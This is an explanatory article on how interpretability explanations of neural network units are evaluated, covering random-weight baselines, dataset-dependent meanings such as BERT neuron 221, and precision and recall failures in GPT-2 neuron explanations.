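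MIS could also fall without the units becoming harder for people to understand. If a unit starts responding to a small detail instead of a colour, or to a second theme as well, DreamSim's average similarities may drop even though people still see the pattern. If colour detectors cause the early peak, turning all the images grey should lower MIS much more after the first epoch than after the last. Testing people on the same units at both stages would show whether they find the units harder to understand after the last epoch.

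The rise during the first epoch came mainly from the later layers, while the early layers hardly improved. Comparisons between trained and untrained units should therefore match them by layer.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison on text. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each normal model and on four altered versions:

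- **All weights random:** new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each weight matrix.
- **Embeddings kept:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words).
- **Step 0:** the model's actual weights from before training.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with new random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation.

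A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using each feature's top exemplars. It then judged whether marked words in other texts fitted the explanation. The score is the probability that the Llama model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

At the largest Pythia size, the scores of the normal model and the three versions with random weights overlap, while the noise control scores close to 0.5. At the smallest size, the random versions score relatively low, and the gap narrows as the models grow. Heap and colleagues publish these scores as curves, without exact averages.

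Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the result, and neither did varying the number of features. Heap and colleagues also tried a very crude SAE on the one-billion-parameter model, with few features and only four of them active at a time. It reproduced the layer's activations much less accurately, but its features had similar interpretability scores.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_i is token i's share of the feature's total activation in its top exemplars, the spread is the entropy:

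H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the normal models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and didn't show this increase, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. Only the normal model had features with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate explanation.

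One feature from an untrained model responds to the word "trainers". Its top exemplars are about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes, so its response depends on the word's spelling rather than its meaning. Another feature responds to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Its written explanation gives almost no information ("Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts"), but the feature is obvious to anyone who sees the marked letters.

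### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE has two parts. For each feature j, the encoder has a list of weights w_j that determines the activation z_j, and the decoder has a direction d_j that the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations x:

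z_j = f(w_j · x + b_j)

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j + a constant

The function f sets most activations to zero. For the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features per SAE, using up to 15 top exemplars for each feature. It then used each description to judge which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues report that a fully trained SAE scored 0.90, while a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). They conclude that a high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

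That version is less random than it sounds, though. "Close" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction r, which allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. A feature can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, as here, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is almost certain not to lie within 0.8 of any given true feature, which is correct, but a partial match of 0.6 may be enough.

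More importantly, the exemplars depend on the encoder, and in this version the encoder could learn freely. The relevant baseline for explaining units by their exemplars is the version with a random, fixed encoder, where the SAE learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In that version, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, which is still surprisingly high for random directions but far below a trained SAE.

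The paper's other main comparisons are also close. The baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72 for editing facts. However, these comparisons are with whichever baseline did best on each test, and the one that reached 0.73 for editing scored only 0.66 for concepts. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

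Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs for four layers of a CLIP vision transformer with random SAEs of the same design. They inspected by eye, without scores, images from several levels of each feature's activation. Some trained features in two of the layers had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Structure that comes from the input

Random units can have coherent exemplars because photographs and texts have a structure of their own, and even a random calculation sorts them by it. The first layer of a convolutional network is the simplest case. A filter multiplies the red, green and blue values in a small patch by its weights and adds up the results. Averaging this over all positions gives, apart from small effects at the image's edges:

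activation = a × average red + b × average green + c × average blue + a constant

Here a, b and c are the sums of the filter's weights for each colour, so before the ReLU the averaged unit depends only on the photograph's overall colour. Suppose the random weights give a = 2, b = −0.5 and c = −1. Leaving out the constant, a sunset with average colour values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gets an activation of 1.2, and a seascape with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 gets −0.7. The top exemplars will be reddish and the bottom ones blue or green. Later layers can also respond to texture, but they still receive the colour information.

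DreamSim registers such differences, so a random unit's MIS falls to 0.5 only if its two ends look alike on average.

In text, the corresponding structure is the repetition of words. Suppose a random direction gives each of 50,000 words a value, with the values following a bell curve. The highest value will be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and typically about 0.2 standard deviations above the second highest. If the surrounding text changes a word's value by much less than this gap, one word will fill all the top examples, and the unit will seem to have a single clear meaning.

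At lower values, the words are closer together. A unit with its threshold three standard deviations above the average would respond to about 67 of the 50,000 words, and these would be unrelated to each other. Korznikov and colleagues tested features on texts that activated them to varying degrees, which may be one reason so few features with a random encoder scored well.

Heap and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose a layer's input x is a combination of many possible causes z, only a few of which are present at a time, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. Multiplying by random weights W gives

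Wx = (WD)z

The same causes remain, but in new directions, and an SAE can find them again. In experiments with artificial data, small random networks also made their outputs look sparser than their inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the network's design. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They also mention an exception in models trained on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure than in random models. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a rare symbol in the record of the game, so a random network has less meaningful structure to carry over from its input.

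### Whether such a score is an error

MIS predicts whether people can match new images to a unit's exemplars. If the top exemplars of a unit in an untrained network are orange and the bottom ones are blue, people can probably match new images by color, so a high score would be correct. The score misleads only if someone takes it as evidence of what the network has learned.

No one seems to have tested people on the untrained ResNet-50's units, so it is not known whether the automatic score rates them too high. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people only on trained networks. It is hard to predict how well people would do, because they see colour easily but may search for a shared object instead.

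For text, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a human check. The researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a small transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them. By this evidence, a high score for a single-token feature is right, because the feature does respond to that token.

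Several people defended SAEs with the same point after the results on random transformers appeared. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse in quality. Another noted that single-token features are the easiest to score, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. This commenter said a random transformer wouldn't have, for example, a feature that tracks position in the text, but cited no test of that. They still considered the study a valid contribution.

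Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in untrained ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation, not of SAEs. But if the features differ in quality and the scores don't, researchers can't use the scores to show that one SAE has found more of what a model learned than another SAE has.

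Bricken and colleagues have a better argument for their features. An SAE learns only from a layer's activations, not from how the rest of the model uses them. If a feature that responds to Arabic text also makes Arabic text more likely in the output, the input data alone can't explain the match. They gave a language model the explanation of a feature or neuron and asked it to predict which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

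### What a random baseline corrects

The conclusion from a random baseline depends on what it leaves intact.

| Baseline | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-50 | All weights | Colours and textures in the images |
| Random Pythia | All weights, or all but the embeddings | Words in the text |
| Random encoder | How each feature responds | Words, and everything the trained model computes |
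| Noise control | The representation of each token | The trained weights, without a consistent link to words |

If a trained model scores no higher than a version with random weights, its score can't be evidence of learning. A random encoder's features are still computed from a trained model's activations, so a high score means that training the SAE may have added little, not that the model has learned nothing.

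Korznikov and colleagues recommend training such baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible and reporting the gap separately for each test. This makes it harder to mistake structure in the input for something the SAE learned. But the gap doesn't measure how much a model has learned, since two sets of features can have the same average score even if one consists entirely of single words and the other includes abstract topics. The ResNet-50's MIS also fell after the first epoch, while its image classification improved.

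A random baseline also doesn't remove faults that affect trained and random models equally. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes scores that are insensitive to the model from scores that a program could earn from clues in how researchers build the test, without reading the explanation. Those clues can be present for both kinds of model. Heap and colleagues' noise control scored near chance, which suggests that such clues alone didn't produce the high scores in their study, but a random baseline without that control would not have ruled this out.

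## BERT neuron 221, whose meaning changes with the dataset

A unit's exemplars also depend on the dataset, so exemplars from two datasets can lead to unrelated explanations of the same unit. The standard example is neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and read the ones that activated this neuron most.

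BERT produces a list of 768 numbers for each token and another for a marker at the start of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the marker's list from the twelfth and final layer as a summary of the sentence. Neuron 221 is one number in that list.

| Dataset | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
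| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
| Random sentences from Wikipedia | 203,736 | Not reported |

A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles, and would have found nothing in those questions to suggest otherwise.

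### How often people saw a pattern

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers, apparently acting as annotators themselves, looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of the 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top or random ones.

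| Ten sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. The standard errors for the first two rows are about 7 or 8 percentage points, so the data can't show whether neurons or random directions look more coherent. Both differ from random sentences by far too much for chance to explain.

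Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. That average probably rests on very few neurons, because only five of the 25 sets came from Quora, so people can have judged at most five neurons on all four datasets. It also doesn't measure how often a pattern carries over from one dataset to another, since one set can contain several patterns.

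In a second analysis, which covered many more cases, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from group to group. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend in any one dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets.

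Based on their percentages, 22% of the pairs with a steady trend in the novels had the same trend in the question-answering passages, compared with the 11% expected if the datasets were unrelated. For the two datasets taken from Wikipedia, the figure was 47%, compared with an expected 15%. Trends therefore recur much more often between similar kinds of text, so a second dataset is a weak test if it resembles the first.

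### Where a dataset's sentences lie

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there.

The first two can produce the effect by themselves. Suppose a unit's activation depends on a sentence's topic and rises by 0.10 when the wording is formal.

| Dataset | Topic | Informal | Formal |
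|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Questions | Mathematics | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The top questions are all about songs, and the top encyclopedia sentences are all about dated events. The two sets share only their formal wording, which a reader of either set would be unlikely to mention. The songs come first because that cluster of questions happens to lie furthest along the neuron's direction. Some cluster will lie furthest along any direction, which is why random directions look as coherent as neurons.

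Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. Formal wording is global in the example, because it raises the activation for every topic in both datasets.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but only among sentences like those in one dataset. Formal wording would be a dataset-level concept if it raised the activation of questions and made no difference to encyclopedia sentences.
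- A **local concept** is a cluster without a direction. Questions about songs lie close together, but no direction makes sentences in general more and more about songs.

There is good evidence for the first cause. A simple classifier could usually tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from.

To test whether the patterns come from local clusters, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top ten sentences resemble each other as closely as they resemble their nearest neighbours in the dataset, which they should if all ten come from one cluster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 when people had seen a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, and within two of the four datasets the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. They conclude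 that the patterns come mainly from local clusters, but the results are better evidence that clusters contribute than that they are the main source.

On the third cause, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

In the Quora data, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One of these outliers, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, is in the top ten for 56 neurons. The next most frequent question, a request for songs similar to a particular song, is in the top ten for 40. "Song titles" may therefore describe Quora's outliers as much as it describes neuron 221. But outliers don't fully explain the effect, which remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the furthest 1% or even 10%.

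### When the person and the program agree

Testing an explanation on new sentences from the same dataset doesn't expose this kind of error. In the example, suppose songs and dated events are rare topics and half of all sentences are formal. A program is given an explanation and has to tell ten new top sentences from ten random ones.

| Explanation | Accuracy on questions | Accuracy on the encyclopedia |
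|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Dated events | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Formal wording | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A person who has read the top questions will answer "songs", and the program will give that answer a perfect score. The only explanation that holds in both datasets scores lower. "Songs" correctly describes how the unit behaves on these questions, but not how it behaves in general.

The same applies to image models. All the pictures in IMI come from ImageNet, so people and DreamSim can agree on an explanation that would fail on other photographs, even if MIS closely matches HIS.

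A sparse-autoencoder feature provides a real case, with a language model in place of the person. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had Gemini Flash explain features from their ten top excerpts, separately for four collections of text. It then predicted the activations from each explanation, and the simulation score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. These are the results for feature 63699 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model:

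| Source of the excerpts | Explanation, shortened | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a mixed collection | Headings, titles and introductions | 0.68 |
| C4, text from the web | Physical properties of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
| Code from GitHub | Assembly language | 0.82 |

Each of the four explanations does well on its own collection, and van der Ben and colleagues accurately present the feature as an example of stable scores, but the explanations are incompatible with one another. They also did less well on two other scores. They scored between 0.60 and 0.65 when the model judged whether a text activates the feature, and between 0.50 and 0.55 when it judged marked words, where guessing gives 0.5.

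Another feature, from the small model Pythia-160M, shows that a change of explanation can be harmless. Its explanations are about bacteria, viruses and disease in three of the collections and about computer viruses in the code, but a broader concept plausibly covers all four.

### Units that may keep one meaning

Neuron 221 is one of the numbers that carry information from layer to layer in BERT. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain that a neuron inside a feedforward layer is more likely to have a meaning of its own because it passes through its own nonlinear function. The numbers carried between layers don't pass through one, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of them. This fits the finding that random directions did as well as neurons.

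Gurnee and colleagues also started from concepts instead of a neuron's top-activating examples. They labelled texts for over 100 properties and searched for neurons that predict those properties. In the middle layers of the Pythia models, some neurons seem to respond to a single property of the text, such as being written in Python, though they add that current methods can't establish this conclusively.

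Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give a different reply in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, a study of *next-token neurons* in GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of such a neuron closely match one token, so when it activates strongly, the model usually predicts that token. They expect this role to stay the same whatever the text.

That is convincing for the neuron's output but less so for what activates it. In their own results, one part of GPT-2 activates the "number" neuron in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another does so in "mobile number" or "passport number". Top excerpts from music journalism would suggest chart positions, and those from official forms identification numbers, even though the predicted word would be the same in both.

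Neo and colleagues also argue that they avoided the problem by using the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. They counted the sources behind 50 sets of top excerpts and found at least two in every set, with an average of 4.3. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

The BERT data suggests that this would happen often. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of each neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one dataset had higher activations than any sentence in the other, so merging the two datasets would give the same top ten as using the higher-activating dataset alone. In the example above, the merged top ten would be all songs.

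Mixing datasets is nevertheless common. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) pools chat conversations and web pages to explain neurons in three recent open models. Taking a fixed number of top examples from each source, and labelling them by source, would keep one source from crowding out the others.

### Tests on sparse-autoencoder features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the BERT finding among the main objections to explaining units by their top examples. Newer tests suggest that some but not all SAE features have the same problem.

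The study by van der Ben and colleagues comes closest to a repetition. It used about 190 features from each of two models, all of them active in all four collections. They measured how similar a feature's explanations were by comparing lists of numbers that represent the explanations' meaning, where 1 is the maximum similarity.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the explanation | 0.94 | 0.95 |
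| The choice of top excerpts from one collection | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The model that wrote the explanation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The collection | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Changing the collection altered the explanations most, but only slightly more than changing the model that wrote them. The similarity measure is also hard to interpret, because the four unrelated explanations of feature 63699 have an average similarity of 0.84, no lower than a typical feature's. Either unrelated explanations are common, or the measure barely separates them from related ones.

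The scores don't help decide whether the difference between collections is real, because they vary just as much within one collection. For one Pythia feature, five selections of top excerpts from the Pile led to almost identical explanations about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Low agreement between collections could therefore be mostly noise.

A more direct test keeps the explanation fixed and changes the text. Karne (2026) did this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using SAE features of Google's Gemma-3-27B and their explanations from the public directory Neuronpedia. Karne took features that responded to the content of a sentence in both English and Russian, and measured how often they failed to respond to other versions of it. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in two alphabets, and text can be converted exactly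 from one to the other.

| Version of the sentence | Failures at layer 16 | Failures at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Every feature had already responded to the English original, so the selection favours English, and Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. This bias doesn't affect the comparison of the two alphabets, where only the letters differ. The failure is milder than neuron 221's. Even in the worst case, about two-thirds of the responses remained, so the explanations are too broad rather than about the wrong thing. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages but didn't test whether that helps.

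*Sensitivity* is the share of texts that activate a feature, among newly written texts that match its explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with automatic scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the zero may be due to the new texts, which started immediately with the relevant words.

Other results are more favourable. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on a search model's representations of medical texts. They described the features using one collection and report that the descriptions carry over to five others. Like the BERT study, theirs represents each passage as a single list of numbers, but all six collections are about medicine or biology, so the test is easier than going from Quora to novels. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*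 (2025) likewise found that a Llama feature linked to made-up answers had similar top examples in a specialised dataset and in ordinary chats, but this was only one feature, which the researchers had picked out as useful.

None of these studies measures how often an SAE feature's explanation fails across very different kinds of text. This would be easy to measure with the data from van der Ben and colleagues, who scored each explanation only on the collection it came from. Scoring each explanation on the other three collections as well would take 12 more tests per feature, or 2,280 for the 190 Pythia features, and would show how much of an explanation's score remains when the dataset changes.

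## GPT-2 neuron explanations that fail outside their top excerpts

An explanation can fail even on new text from the same dataset. It may cover only some of the text that activates a unit, or it may also cover text that doesn't. The best measurements of both errors are for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because OpenAI published an explanation for every neuron in the model.

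### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write these explanations and to score them. The method has since become mostly of historical interest, but later scores build on it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
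2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the activation on each token of some test excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the simulation score.

Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test. They replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed:

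ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated values)/(change with the neuron's average value)

The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Calculating it took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Top excerpts and random text

The simulation score depends heavily on which excerpts are used for testing. If a neuron is active in one excerpt out of 1,000, five random excerpts will contain an activation only about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the score mostly compares the predictions with small fluctuations around zero. Polysemantic neurons cause another problem, because there may be no short explanation that covers everything that activates them.

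Bills and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one on random text alone and one on a mixture of top and random excerpts. The mixture was meant to show how well the method would work if polysemantic neurons weren't a problem. It produced higher scores, but most were still low. In layer 10, the average was 0.147. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. (The order of the excerpts in OpenAI's files also gives away part of the answer, as Chen found.)

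A search for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain well raised the average score to 0.718. Because the search optimised that score, the increase is weak evidence that the explanations became more accurate.

OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons have explanations that score at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these explanations account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The announcement warns that even they could do very poorly on text unlike the test excerpts.

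### How people judged the explanations

Contractors wrote their own explanations and evaluated GPT-4's. OpenAI reports that people's explanations were better than GPT-4's, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores. This preference matters because an explanation could in principle help the simulator without making sense to a person.

Agreement between people and the simulator doesn't show that the preferred explanations were right. For a neuron that responds to dogs, people may prefer "animals" to "living things", and the simulator may score it higher, but both explanations are too broad. If people see only top excerpts, they see nothing that contradicts "animals". Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed during the project that explanations were too broad.

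The same neuron can also get quite different explanations depending on the prompt. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* lists ratings, apparently by people on a five-point scale, of explanations from several prompts. For neuron 674 in layer 42, the original prompt produced "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", rated 4.6. A prompt labelled "summary" produced "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English", rated 2.6.

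### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 excerpts, including 100 about dogs, 100 about cats (20 of them about black cats) and 300 about other animals. One neuron activates on every dog excerpt and another on every cat excerpt, and neither activates on anything else. The dog neuron's explanation is "animals", and the cat neuron's is "black cats".

| | Dog neuron, "animals" | Cat neuron, "black cats" |
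|---|---|---|
| Active, and the explanation fits | 100 | 20 |
| Active, but it doesn't fit | 0 | 80 |
| Inactive, but it fits | 400 | 0 |
| Inactive, and it doesn't fit | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two-choice accuracy | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Recall is calculated only from the activating excerpts, so it doesn't show that "animals" is too broad. *Precision* is the share of excerpts fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and it can be high even though "black cats" is too narrow. Accuracy shows neither error, because most excerpts are about something else. An explanation that fitted no excerpts would also have an accuracy of 0.99.

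For the two-choice row, a rater who knows only the explanation sees one excerpt that activates the neuron and one that doesn't. The rater picks the excerpt that fits the explanation and guesses if both or neither do. With the explanation "animals", the rater guesses only when the inactive excerpt is also about an animal, which is 4% of the time.

The explanation "animals" is too broad for a neuron that responds to dogs, but the error doesn't show in the top excerpts because they are all about dogs. Adding five random excerpts helps little. If 4% of excerpts are about other animals, the chance that at least one of the five is about another animal is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, so "animals" would usually still look perfect.

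If a neuron activates for cats of any colour, testing on its top excerpts will normally show that the explanation "black cats" is too narrow, since most cats in them will be some other colour. But if the neuron activates slightly more for black cats than for others, all of its top 20 excerpts would be about black cats. GPT-4 would probably write "black cats", and a test on excerpts from the same group would confirm it. Five random excerpts would rarely reveal the mistake, since they would include a cat of another colour only 4% of the time.

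### New text for 300 confident explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for both errors in OpenAI's explanations. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

To find explanations that were too broad, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on that word or phrase. To find explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and they removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

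On average, more than a third of the phrases that fit an explanation left the neuron inactive (precision 0.64), and half of what activated the neuron didn't fit the explanation (recall 0.50). The *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active. This makes the recall test strict, because an explanation that describes only the strong activations is marked down for missing the weak ones. But it makes the precision test lenient, because even a faint activation counts as a success, so the low precision is the more damaging result.

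Among these neurons, the simulation score barely correlated with the F1 score (−0.1). The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so this shows only that the simulation score can't identify the best of the high-scoring explanations. It may still be useful across its whole range.

Huang and colleagues describe how an explanation with low precision can still get a high simulation score. OpenAI's score uses five top-activating and five random excerpts. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random excerpts will reveal the mistake about 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' test would reveal it immediately, because about half of its phrases would contain "2001".

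Some of the errors have a clear pattern:

- **"Days of the week":** The neuron often stays inactive if "on" doesn't come before the day, and it also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The explanation is too broad and too narrow at once.
- **"Small or minor changes, issues or improvements":** When Huang and colleagues replaced words such as "negligible" and "minor" with "drastic" and "major", the neuron activated about as strongly. It seems to respond to the size of a change in either direction.

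They read 100 explanations that missed some of the activating text and found at least six in which the missing words were opposites like these. More often, the missing words shared a theme unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons. Explanations based on a word's form, such as its spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the others (0.62).

Some explanations are unclear about what they cover. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Removing ambiguous sentences reduces this problem, but the measured precision still depends on how GPT-3.5 interprets such phrases.

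Using several neurons with similar explanations improved the result, but 16 random neurons did almost as well as 16 with similar explanations. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the neurons' activations whether a text fits the explanation. With one neuron, the classifier's F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron from the same layer. With 16, it was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

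### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. Huang and colleagues tested for an effect by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL correctly completes both "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year the model uses, replacing its activation on the second prompt with its activation on the first should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

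They ran such tests for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 pairs of sentences per task. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons they were considering and chose which ones to swap in three ways:

- at random
- by how confidently GPT-4 had linked the neuron to the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activation followed the concept's words in the test sentences

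Swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by activation worked far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Some neurons therefore do matter for these concepts, but choosing by explanation missed them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

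The swapping test goes beyond what the explanations were written to do. OpenAI stated that the explanations describe only which text activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model. A correct explanation could fail the test because many other neurons carry the same information. This doesn't excuse the low precision on new text, because the explanations are meant to describe which text activates a neuron. The swapping result matters most to someone who wants to use the explanations to edit a model.

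### Which metrics detect both errors

The two tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* correspond to these two errors. Both start with a correct explanation, represented by a label on every input that fits it. The *Missing Labels test* removes half of these labels at random, and the *Extra Labels test* adds about as many wrong labels as there are correct ones.

Either change should lower a metric's score, and a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough. A metric passes if its score falls for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 metrics passed. The table gives the share of real neurons whose score fell, for those five and some of the others.

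| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
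| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

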